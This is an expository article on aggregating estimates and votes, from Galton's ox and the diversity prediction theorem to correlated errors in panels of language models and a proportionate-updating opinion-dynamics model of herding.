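# Averaging the Judgements of Many AI Systems: Proportionate Updating, the Wisdom of Crowds and Herding

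## Why the average of many judgements can be accurate

When many people estimate an unknown number, the average of their answers is often closer to the truth than a typical member's answer. Statisticians and psychologists have studied this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, for more than a century. Developers of artificial intelligence now rely on it too: they put one question to several AI systems, or to one system several times, and combine the answers. Whether this works depends on how much the members' errors differ before they have any contact, and on how their opinions change once they hear one another. Opinion-dynamics models describe those changes mathematically.

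### Galton's ox

The best-known case comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible entry cards and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb against a dressed weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent. He chose the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too low or too high.

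Popular accounts often give the average guess, 1,197 lb, instead of the middlemost one. Galton published the exact average three weeks later in *Ballot Box* (1907), after a correspondent named Hooker had worked out an approximate one from the printed table. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the archived worksheets and found errors in the published numbers. The middlemost guess was actually 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, so the average was exactly right.

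The result for one ox proves little. A reader from Cornwall objected at the time that most entrants in such contests were butchers and farmers, so Galton had measured the judgement of experts rather than of ordinary people. Galton thought the guesses were too many and too wild to have come mostly from experts, but admitted he had no facts to test this.

### Errors and averages

The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the truth. Suppose one butcher could guess the weight of the same ox on many mornings with no memory of earlier guesses. The butcher's bias is the average error of the guesses, and the variance is their average squared distance from their own mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses the familiar picture of a dartboard, where a tight cluster far from the bullseye has high bias and low variance, and a wide scatter centred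 on the bullseye has low bias and high variance. The expected squared error of a single guess equals the squared bias plus the variance. If the butcher's guesses are independent, averaging N of them divides the variance by N but does not change the bias.

"Average" can mean several things. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle value when the estimates are sorted. The geometric mean is the Nth root of the product of N estimates, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For guesses of 100, 1,000 and 100,000, the mean is 33,700, the median is 1,000 and the geometric mean is about 2,154.

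The choice between the mean and the median matters most when some guesses are wild. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that the mean minimises the total squared distance to the members' estimates, while the median minimises the total absolute distance. If a few fairgoers had written down a million pounds, they would have moved Galton's mean a long way but barely moved the median. The median also works for judgements that have only an order, such as exam grades, whereas the mean of A, B and C has no meaning until someone turns the letters into numbers. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, and the same holds in the other direction. The median is therefore always at least as accurate as about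 half the group, which is not guaranteed for the mean.

The geometric mean suits quantities that people know only to within a factor of ten or so, where a guess ten times too high should cancel out one ten times too low. Raw guesses at such quantities have a long tail of very high values, but according to *Crowd control*, a study of how people estimate large numbers, the logarithms of those guesses are spread much more symmetrically. Using the geometric mean for such quantities is only a rule of thumb. When people estimated the value of jars in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, the mean and the median did about equally well and the geometric mean did slightly worse.

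### The diversity identity

For the mean there is an exact relation between the accuracy of a group and the disagreement inside it. Call the truth t, the members' estimates x₁ to x_N, and their mean m. Each member's error splits into two parts:

x_i − t = (x_i − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides:

(x_i − t)² = (x_i − m)² + 2(x_i − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over the members. The deviations x_i − m sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and rearranging what remains gives

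(m − t)² = average of (x_i − t)² − average of (x_i − m)²

Collective error equals average individual squared error minus group diversity. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's answer and the truth, and group diversity is the variance of the members' opinions around their mean.

If the true value is 100 and three estimates are 90, 105 and 120, their mean is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The squared errors of the individual estimates are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their squared distances from the mean are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. The squared error of the mean is the difference between these two averages, 175 − 150 = 25.

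Machine-learning researchers call the result the ambiguity decomposition, which Wood and colleagues credit to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), and social scientists call it Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. It holds when the error is squared and the group's estimate is the arithmetic mean, but it fails for the median. It also holds for the geometric mean if the estimates and the truth are measured on a logarithmic scale.

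Since diversity is never negative, the group's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. More disagreement does not always make a group more accurate, even though diversity is subtracted, because the same estimates determine both diversity and the average individual error. A change that raises diversity can also raise the average individual error, and by a larger amount. In the example, changing the highest guess from 120 to 150 raises diversity from 150 to 650, but it also raises the average individual squared error from 175 to 875, so the collective error rises from 25 to 225. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a two-person case in which diversity somewhat more than triples and the collective error grows more than fortyfold. Disagreement helps when members err in different directions by similar amounts, but not when it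 comes from adding someone who is badly wrong.

*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined half a century of economists' predictions in a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For forecasts of American GDP, collective error tended to be larger in quarters with more disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. This rules out disagreement as a sign of accuracy, but it does not prove that diversity does harm. Simulated forecasters with no bias showed the same pattern, because the mean of more scattered forecasts is noisier.

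They also found that, across 8,650 forecasts of ten indicators, the mean beat every economist in only 1.7 per cent of cases and beat most of them in 66.8 per cent. In one survey of 39 economists, four extreme answers pulled the mean so far off that 85 per cent of the participants did better. If the forecasters had been independent and unbiased, with the same spread, the mean would have beaten most of them 99.8 per cent of the time. The gap between 66.8 and 99.8 per cent suggests that on a typical question the economists were wrong in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove a shared error.

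### Language models as members of a crowd

A language model is a large neural network that uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next word or fragment of a word. To write an answer, the software draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each draw can involve chance, so the same question may get the answer "3 million" on one run and "8 million" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely fragments.

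Asking one model the same question thirty times therefore means taking thirty draws from one distribution. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, using 15 models and 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly. They formed teams of two to thirty copies of a model, gave every copy the same prompt, and combined the answers by the geometric mean because the true values ranged from far below one to numbers with dozens of digits. Such a team is like the butcher who judges one ox on thirty mornings. Averaging can cancel the scatter between draws, but not the model's bias on that question. Combining the answers of several different models is closer to asking several butchers, and the models' biases can also cancel if they point in different directions.

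An AI judge is a language model that grades, labels or compares outputs, often those of other models, in place of a human reviewer. Developers who distrust a single judge use a panel and take a vote. However, the judges on a panel can be wrong on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges gave the wrong label on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

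An AI forecaster gives probabilities for future events. It is usually a general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human predictions dated from 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. The leading system uses an ensemble of models.

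The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for another from a year later.

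Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting honestly. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the diversity identity applies to it, so the score of an averaged forecast equals the members' average score minus the variance of their probabilities.

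Adding forecasters does not always make the average more accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasters with ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The weaker bots' individual errors outweighed any benefit from the diversity they added.

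### Two ways to agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the truth is 100 and three members of a panel answer 116, 118 and 120. Their answers are close together, but all are too high. Two quite different histories could lead to these answers.

In one group, the members never had any contact, but they relied on the same misleading information or learned from the same sources, and each arrived at a figure that was too high. Their errors are 16, 18 and 20. The shared error is 18, which averaging does not remove. The remainders of −2, 0 and 2 are private error, which averaging cancels.

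In the other history, the members began with estimates of 80, 100 and 120, whose mean is exactly right. Then the member who thought 120 spoke first, and the others moved to 116 and 118. This is herding, in which members converge by copying one another, so the later opinions add little information. Galton's contest left little room for herding because the guesses were, in his words, "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

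The final answers are the same in both cases, but herding and shared error need different remedies. Collecting members' first opinions before anyone speaks, and averaging those, is enough to prevent herding. It doesn't help with shared error, because the first opinions are already wrong, so the panel needs different members or outside information. How much averaging can still help depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate across questions.

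The two can also occur together. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a group with a common bias tend to move toward the more common estimates when they learn one another's, and so cluster more tightly around a wrong value. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw something similar in debate, a procedure in which several language models see one another's answers and revise their own over rounds. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within teams by 93 per cent but changed the shared part of the error by about one per cent. The shared error existed before the models saw one another's answers, but anyone who saw only the final, nearly unanimous answers could not have distinguished it from herding.

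## How shared error limits what averaging can do

Over many questions, a panel's shared error itself has two components, so the error of member k on question j, written e_jk, has three parts:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The overall bias μ is the average error over all members and questions. The extra error that every member makes on question j is c_j, which averages to zero over all questions. The shared error on question j is therefore μ + c_j, and the private error u_jk is the remainder. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error this way for repeated answers from one language model, but the split applies equally to a panel of different members.

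Suppose farmers judge hundreds of cattle instead of one ox. Across all the animals, their guesses average 20 lb too high, so μ = 20. Every farmer also guesses too high on animals with thick coats and too low on animals with dense builds, and these shared errors have a standard deviation of 30 lb. Each farmer also makes independent errors, with a standard deviation of 40 lb. A single farmer's mean squared error is 20² + 30² + 40² = 2,900.

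In an average of n farmers, μ and c_j stay at full size, while the variance of independent private errors shrinks to one nth. Write A for the variance of c_j over the questions and B for the variance of the private errors. The expected squared error of the average is then

μ² + A + B/n

The expected squared error is 400 + 900 + 400 = 1,700 for the average of four farmers' guesses and 1,316 for the average of a hundred, and adding more farmers never brings it below 1,300. The typical error in pounds, which is the square root of these figures, falls from 54 for one farmer to 41 for four and 36 for a hundred.

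Taking the median instead does not lower this limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the shared error passes unchanged through any rule whose result rises by 10 when every answer rises by 10. The mean, the median and any weighted average whose weights add up to one all behave this way. Getting below the limit requires either information that the answers do not contain, such as the true weights of earlier animals, or different farmers.

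### The effective number

The same limit can be expressed as a correlation between members' errors, which can be compared across panels. Leaving bias aside for now, the variance of one member's error over the questions is s² = A + B. Two members' errors vary together only through c_j, so their covariance is A and their correlation is ρ = A/(A + B). For the farmers, ρ is 900/2,500 = 0.36.

The variance of a sum of n errors contains n terms for the members taken singly, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) terms for the ordered pairs, each equal to ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

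[n s² + n(n − 1)ρs²] / n² = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches a floor of ρs². If the correlation differs between pairs, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation, provided all members have the same variance.

An average of m independent members would have variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number, the count of independent members whose average would be as accurate:

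effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965). However large n becomes, the effective number stays below 1/ρ.

| Members (n) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 7.69 | 2.38 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.4, nine members are worth about two independent ones, and adding another 991 raises that by only about a third of an independent member. The average correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 0.39. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that when information sources have jointly normal errors, a set of dependent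 sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

The effective number can mislead in two situations, one of which is a constant bias. Correlation describes how errors vary around their average, so an error that is the same on every question does not affect it. Suppose the farmers all tended to guess 20 lb too high on every animal, but their errors were otherwise independent. Then ρ would be zero and the effective number for a thousand farmers would be a thousand, but their average would still be about 20 lb too high.

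The effective number can also rise because the members get worse. If the farmers became careless and their private scatter grew from 40 to 90 lb, ρ would fall from 0.36 to 0.1 and the ceiling on the effective number would rise from 2.8 to 10. The error of an infinitely large crowd would stay the same, and any finite panel would do worse than before. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič accept a lower ρ as evidence of useful diversity only if A also falls and the team's answers improve.

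### Majority votes

Similar limits apply when a panel votes on verdicts instead of averaging numbers. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on voting in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose between two possible answers, and that each is right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As votes accumulate, the share that are correct settles near p, which is more than half.

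If voters are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78 per cent of the time, a vote of nine 90 per cent and a vote of twenty-five 98 per cent. If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When nine independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 27 per cent of the time.

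Independent advisers often disagree even when each is highly accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that twenty independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.9 have a correct majority more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61 per cent of cases. Independent advisers should almost never all be wrong together. Nine with an accuracy of 0.7 would all be wrong about once in 50,000 questions. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all be wrong on three questions in ten, and nobody looking at the votes alone could tell those questions from the ones they all got right.

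Weaker correlation also limits what averaging can do. If a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, the share of correct votes is an average. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is correct. With n votes and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the share is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. As n grows, this falls towards p(1 − p)ρ but not below it, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also shows. Even in a large panel, then, correlated errors make the share of correct votes vary around p from question to question, and the majority is wrong whenever the share drops below half.

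How often a majority is right depends on more than the voters' average accuracy, p, and the pairwise correlation between their votes, ρ. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, notes that pairwise correlations do not determine the chance of three voters all being right, so the calculation needs a fuller model. It uses one in which each question has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For three voters with an average accuracy of 0.7, the majority's accuracy in this model is 0.784 when ρ is 0, 0.722 when ρ is 0.4 and 0.7 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.4 therefore removes about three quarters of the benefit of voting.

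Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived the limit for very large panels. In their model each voter forms a hidden score, √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε, in which W is common to all voters and ε is private, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A voter is right when the score falls below a cut-off that makes the voter's overall accuracy p. With endless voters the private parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong exactly when the common part lies above the cut-off. The probability of this is

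Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A single voter with p = 0.8 is wrong 20 per cent of the time. An endless panel of such voters is wrong 0.4 per cent of the time if ρ is 0.1, 9 per cent if it is 0.4 and 17 per cent if it is 0.8. (This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the resulting votes, so its values do not match the columns of the table above.)

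A majority vote can tolerate some shared error, whereas an average of estimates retains all of it. If a common error lowers every voter's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6, it does no harm to a majority vote among many voters, because each is still right more than half the time. Shared error does harm on questions that a typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right, and on those questions adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

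### Jurors who share the same evidence

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) doubt the literal reading of Condorcet's theorem, that a big enough jury can solve any case. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and it looks as though only the culprit could have left it there. Adding jurors wouldn't help, because they would all be looking at the same misleading hair.

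Condorcet's model assumes that votes are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List argue that this fails in a courtroom, because jurors learn about the truth only through the evidence. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty, and learns that the first ten jurors have voted for acquittal, will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote for acquittal too. Their model therefore treats votes as independent given the evidence rather than given the truth. Competence in this model is the probability, again above one half, that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would.

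As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to arrive at this ideal reading, but the probability that it is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90 per cent of cases and each juror reads it ideally 80 per cent of the time. One juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, where the second term covers a juror who misreads misleading evidence and reaches the right verdict by accident. The majority of a nine-member jury is right 88 per cent of the time, and the majority of a larger jury is right at most 90 per cent of the time.

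Even a unanimous vote cannot raise confidence above this ceiling. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset, a unanimous vote to convict by an enormous jury would justify only 90 per cent confidence in guilt. Dietrich and List observe that if conviction required 95 per cent confidence, a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough to convict.

Copying between jurors need not lower the limit in this way. Suppose each juror is right with probability 0.7 when judging alone, but sometimes copies one opinion leader. If jurors copy a fifth of the time, each is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 when the leader is wrong, so a large jury outvotes the leader. If they copy two fifths of the time, that probability drops to 0.42, and a large jury repeats the leader's mistakes. Weak copying therefore only slows the jury's approach to certainty, whereas misleading evidence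 limits its accuracy even if the jurors never meet.

Language models resemble these jurors up to a point. They learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, and if a false claim is common there, asking more models trained on the same text will not correct it. Models do share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

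But the jurors in the theorem all see exactly the same evidence, whereas models' training data overlap without being identical, and a model that searches the web or runs a calculation has some evidence of its own. Condorcet's conclusion is most plausible when every member has private evidence, as when several doctors each run an independent test on one patient. Dietrich and List also assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence well. Models might instead all misread it in the same way, even when the correct answer is somewhere in their training text, and a panel would then do worse than its evidence allows.

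A correlation between models' errors does not prove that shared text caused it. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that peculiarities of the questions or mistakes in the answer key would also make models err together, although mistakes in the key accounted for little of the common error in their data. The same-evidence theorem is best taken as a warning that a ceiling may exist, but it gives no way to calculate where the ceiling lies for a panel of models.

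### Hard questions and dependent answers

Two judges' errors can correlate even if the judges don't depend on each other. Engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independently written versions will still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

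They illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. The coins do not influence each other. Each lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of trials. In fact both do so in 26 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The extra percentage point equals the variance of the probability of tails. Likewise, the failures of two program versions are independent over all inputs only if every input is equally difficult.

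With AI judges the effect can be much larger. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.9 on 80 per cent of items and with probability 0.2 on the other 20 per cent, which contain some trap. Its overall accuracy is 0.76. If nine such judges were independent across all items, their majority would be right 96 per cent of the time. If they share the same traps and are independent only within each item, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the traps wrong. The correlation between two judges' errors is then 0.43, and the effective number of independent judges is about two, even though no judge influences another.

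This also explains why repairing Condorcet's theorem is difficult. If we hold fixed the question and everything else the voters have in common, their votes are plausibly independent. But on some questions voters will then be right less than half the time, so the theorem's other condition, competence, fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence. In the version of the theorem it favours, a large group is right when the circumstances favour the truth, wrong when they favour the other side, and right half the time when they favour neither.

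Voting can improve reliability even when errors correlate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, but systems that took a two-out-of-three vote failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single versions. Some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions. Two-out-of-three voting helps when most failures occur on inputs that only a minority of versions get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed the opposite case, in which 60 per cent of versions fail on a certain set of inputs and none fail elsewhere, so every added version makes the system worse.

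Judgements are dependent given the question only if they still vary together when the question is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who are more lenient in sunny weather. If the same case were tried on many different days, the jurors' votes would shift together with the weather, even though the evidence never changed. Herding also makes votes shift together on the same evidence.

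If each panel member answers each question only once, a researcher can't tell whether the members share a usual error on a question or whether their answers also vary together around it. The researcher has to put the same question to the panel many times and check whether the members' deviations from their usual answers are correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with teams of copies of one model before any debate. Across all questions, two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.91, but on a given question within one run the correlation was practically zero. Some runs had used a different version of the prompt, which affected all teammates at once. Until the researchers allowed for this, teammates' answers in one model appeared to have a correlation of up to 0.65 on a given question.

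Measures of difficulty are a weaker substitute for repetition. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* grouped its items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and this explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. The rest is not necessarily due to dependence between the judges, who had no contact. Some items that people find easy may still mislead language models, and human disagreement would not reveal them.

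When members' answers depend on one another even after accounting for the question, the remedy is to keep the members apart, as with herding, or to vary the prompt between them. Isolation doesn't help members who are already independent but make the same mistakes. The panel then needs other members or other evidence.

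## The model in which opinions move toward the group average

Whether contact between members does harm depends on how each member responds to what it hears. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) studies one of the simplest responses. Every member learns the group's average and moves towards it in proportion to the gap, but is also pulled towards its own first opinion. This is a form of proportionate updating, in which a member changes its opinion in proportion to what it encounters. The rule is simple enough to solve on paper, so we can work out exactly when contact improves a group's answer and when it makes the answer worse.

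### The equation

Write x_i(t) for the opinion of member i at time t, x_i(0) for its first opinion and m(t) for the arithmetic mean of all opinions. The rate at which an opinion changes is

dx_i/dt = α[m(t) − x_i(t)] + β[x_i(0) − x_i(t)] + noise

The first term is social influence, which pulls each member's opinion towards the mean. The pull is stronger the further the opinion is from the mean, and α sets its strength. The second term is the member's own conviction, which pulls the opinion back towards the member's first opinion with strength β. It is zero at the start and grows in proportion to how far the opinion has moved. The noise stands for members' second thoughts. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), who introduced the model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe the noise as information that people already had but previously disregarded.

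The equation has no term for the truth, so members get no information about whether they are moving closer to it. The pull toward the group average is the same for a member who is right as for one who is wrong. In the simplest version, α and β are also the same for everyone.

The equation treats time as continuous, but a version with separate rounds behaves similarly. Suppose a member's first opinion is 10, the group mean is 100, and α and β are both 0.2. In the first round, the opinion rises by 0.2 × 90 = 18, to 28. In the second, influence raises it by 0.2 × 72 = 14.4 and conviction lowers it by 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, which leaves 38.8. After the third round, it is 45.3. The steps keep shrinking as the opinion approaches 55, where the two effects cancel.

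### From the growth of firms to the movement of opinions

*The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (Schweitzer, 2019) derives this equation from a rule about companies. In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm grows in proportion to its current size, so that dx/dt = gx, where x is the size and g the growth rate. If g is constant, the firm grows exponentially when g is positive and shrinks towards zero when g is negative. Gibrat let g vary at random, so firm sizes follow a lognormal distribution. Their logarithms form a bell curve, and the sizes themselves have a long tail of very large values.

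Schweitzer extends the rule by adding terms that do not depend on the firm's own size. A small constant inflow, for example, stops a shrinking quantity from vanishing. Physicists use the same structure for a particle in a liquid, which friction slows in proportion to its speed while random collisions keep it moving. The opinion model has this form too, as becomes clear when all the terms containing x_i are collected:

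dx_i/dt = −(α + β)x_i + αm + βx_i(0) + noise

Each opinion decays in proportion to its own size, and the group mean and the member's first opinion top it up again.

The influence term works like a flat tax whose proceeds the government shares out equally, another of Schweitzer's examples. Each member pays αx_i and receives αm. If the government keeps nothing, the total stays the same, but large holdings shrink and small ones grow.

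This model is fairly loosely related to Gibrat's. Both involve proportional change, but here the change is proportional to the gap between an opinion and the group average. Opinions therefore draw together, whereas the sizes of Gibrat's firms drift apart over time. The lognormal distribution appears here only as an assumption about the first opinions, which is reasonable for many factual questions. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found no statistically significant departure from a lognormal distribution on 84 per cent of 32 questions.

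### Where the opinions settle

Leave out the noise and average the equation over all members. The gaps m − x_i sum to zero, so the influence term disappears:

dm/dt = β[m(0) − m(t)]

At the start m(t) equals m(0), so the right-hand side is zero and the mean does not change. The arithmetic mean therefore stays at m(0) at all later times, however strong the influence is.

The members' distances from the mean do change. Let d_i be the deviation x_i − m. Since m is constant,

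dd_i/dt = −(α + β)d_i(t) + βd_i(0)

and the solution is

d_i(t) = d_i(0) × [β + αe^(−(α+β)t)] / (α + β)

The exponential term decays to zero, so each deviation shrinks to β/(α + β) of its original size. Group diversity, the variance of the opinions, is multiplied by the square of that factor. If influence and conviction are equally strong, every member settles halfway between its first opinion and the mean, and diversity falls to a quarter of its original value. Without conviction, all members converge to the mean.

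The sum α + β determines how fast the opinions settle, but only the ratio of α to β determines where. It is therefore convenient to work with influence's share of the total weight, s = α/(α + β). Member i ends at

(1 − s) × x_i(0) + s × m

which is a weighted average of its own first opinion and the group's.

Noise moves the mean only a little. The members' random changes are independent, so they largely cancel in the mean, and conviction pulls it back. With the hundred agents and very weak noise that Mavrodiev and Schweitzer use in their simulations, the mean typically varies by about a thousandth of its own size. Without conviction, it would slowly drift away at random.

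### Why the geometric mean rises

If the group reports its arithmetic mean, influence of this kind cannot change the accuracy of its answer. But Mavrodiev and Schweitzer judge the group by its geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses can pull the arithmetic mean far above most of the other guesses. An experiment with students that Mavrodiev and colleagues discuss gives some support for this choice. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in only 21.3 per cent of cases, compared with 77.1 per cent for the geometric mean.

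Suppose five members begin with opinions of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 350. Their arithmetic mean is 100 and their geometric mean is about 47. The table shows the opinions they settle on, with the error of the geometric mean for two possible true values.

| Influence's share (s) | Final opinions | Geometric mean | If the truth is 60 | If the truth is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 20, 40, 80, 350 | 47 | 22% too low | 17% too high |
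| 10% | 19, 28, 46, 82, 325 | 58 | 3% too low | 45% too high |
| 20% | 28, 36, 52, 84, 300 | 67 | 11% too high | 67% too high |
| 50% | 55, 60, 70, 90, 225 | 86 | 43% too high | 115% too high |

When each opinion moves 10 per cent of the way to the group average, the four lowest rise by 9, 8, 6 and 2, and the highest falls by 25. These changes cancel, so the arithmetic mean stays the same. In relative terms, the lowest opinion nearly doubles, from 10 to 19, while the highest falls by only 7 per cent, from 350 to 325. The geometric mean depends on relative changes, so it rises.

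The geometric mean rises for any set of positive opinions that are not all equal. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms. The logarithm of member i's final opinion is therefore at least (1 − s) ln x_i(0) + s ln m. Averaging over the members shows that the logarithm of the final geometric mean is at least (1 − s) ln G + s ln m, where G is the initial geometric mean. The arithmetic mean m is larger than G, so the final geometric mean must be larger than G too. It approaches m as conviction weakens but never exceeds it.

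Reporting the median would not avoid the drift. The order of the members never changes, so the median member stays in the middle and moves towards the mean like everyone else. In the example, the median goes from 40 to 46, 52 and 70. It would fall only if it started above the arithmetic mean, which is rare when the long tail is on the high side.

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer write the final geometric mean as an infinite series in powers of the first opinions' deviations from the arithmetic mean. Without noise, the series is an expansion of the calculation in the table, which shrinks every deviation by the same factor and takes the geometric mean of the resulting opinions. The direct calculation is safer because the series does not converge if any first opinion is more than twice the arithmetic mean, as 350 is here.

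### When the drift helps

If the true value lies below the initial geometric mean, the drift takes the group's answer further from it, so any influence makes the answer worse. If the true value is 40, the group starts 17 per cent too high and can end up at more than twice the true value.

If the truth lies above the first geometric mean, some influence reduces the group's error, but too much increases it. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer measure collective error as the squared difference between the logarithms of the group's answer and the truth. By this measure, an answer that overshoots the truth is still better than the group's first answer if it is too high by a smaller factor than the first was too low. If the truth is 60, the geometric mean can rise to 77 before the group is worse off than at the start. It reaches 77 when influence has about 34 per cent of the weight.

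By the same reasoning, influence can do no harm if the truth is above 68, the geometric mean of 47 and 100. Influence can at most bring everyone to 100, and even that is closer to the truth than the starting point of 47. If the truth is above 100, more influence is always better.

To explore the same conditions numerically, the two authors drew first opinions from lognormal distributions with a log variance of 0.72 and calculated the final collective error for many combinations of α and β. With this spread, the arithmetic mean is about 43 per cent above the geometric mean, so influence can move the group by at most that much.

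They first placed the truth at about two and a half times the starting geometric mean. In that case, more influence always reduced the error, and more conviction preserved it. They suggest that a group starting below the truth has a chance of reaching it exactly, but this group could not, because even complete agreement would leave it about 42 per cent short.

When they put the truth about 11 per cent below the starting point, any influence made the group's answer worse, and conviction limited the damage. When they put it about 11 per cent above, moderate influence brought the group's answer to the truth, but once α exceeded roughly 0.5 the answer became worse than at the start. This threshold applies only to the values of β in their calculations, because doubling both parameters leaves the final opinions unchanged.

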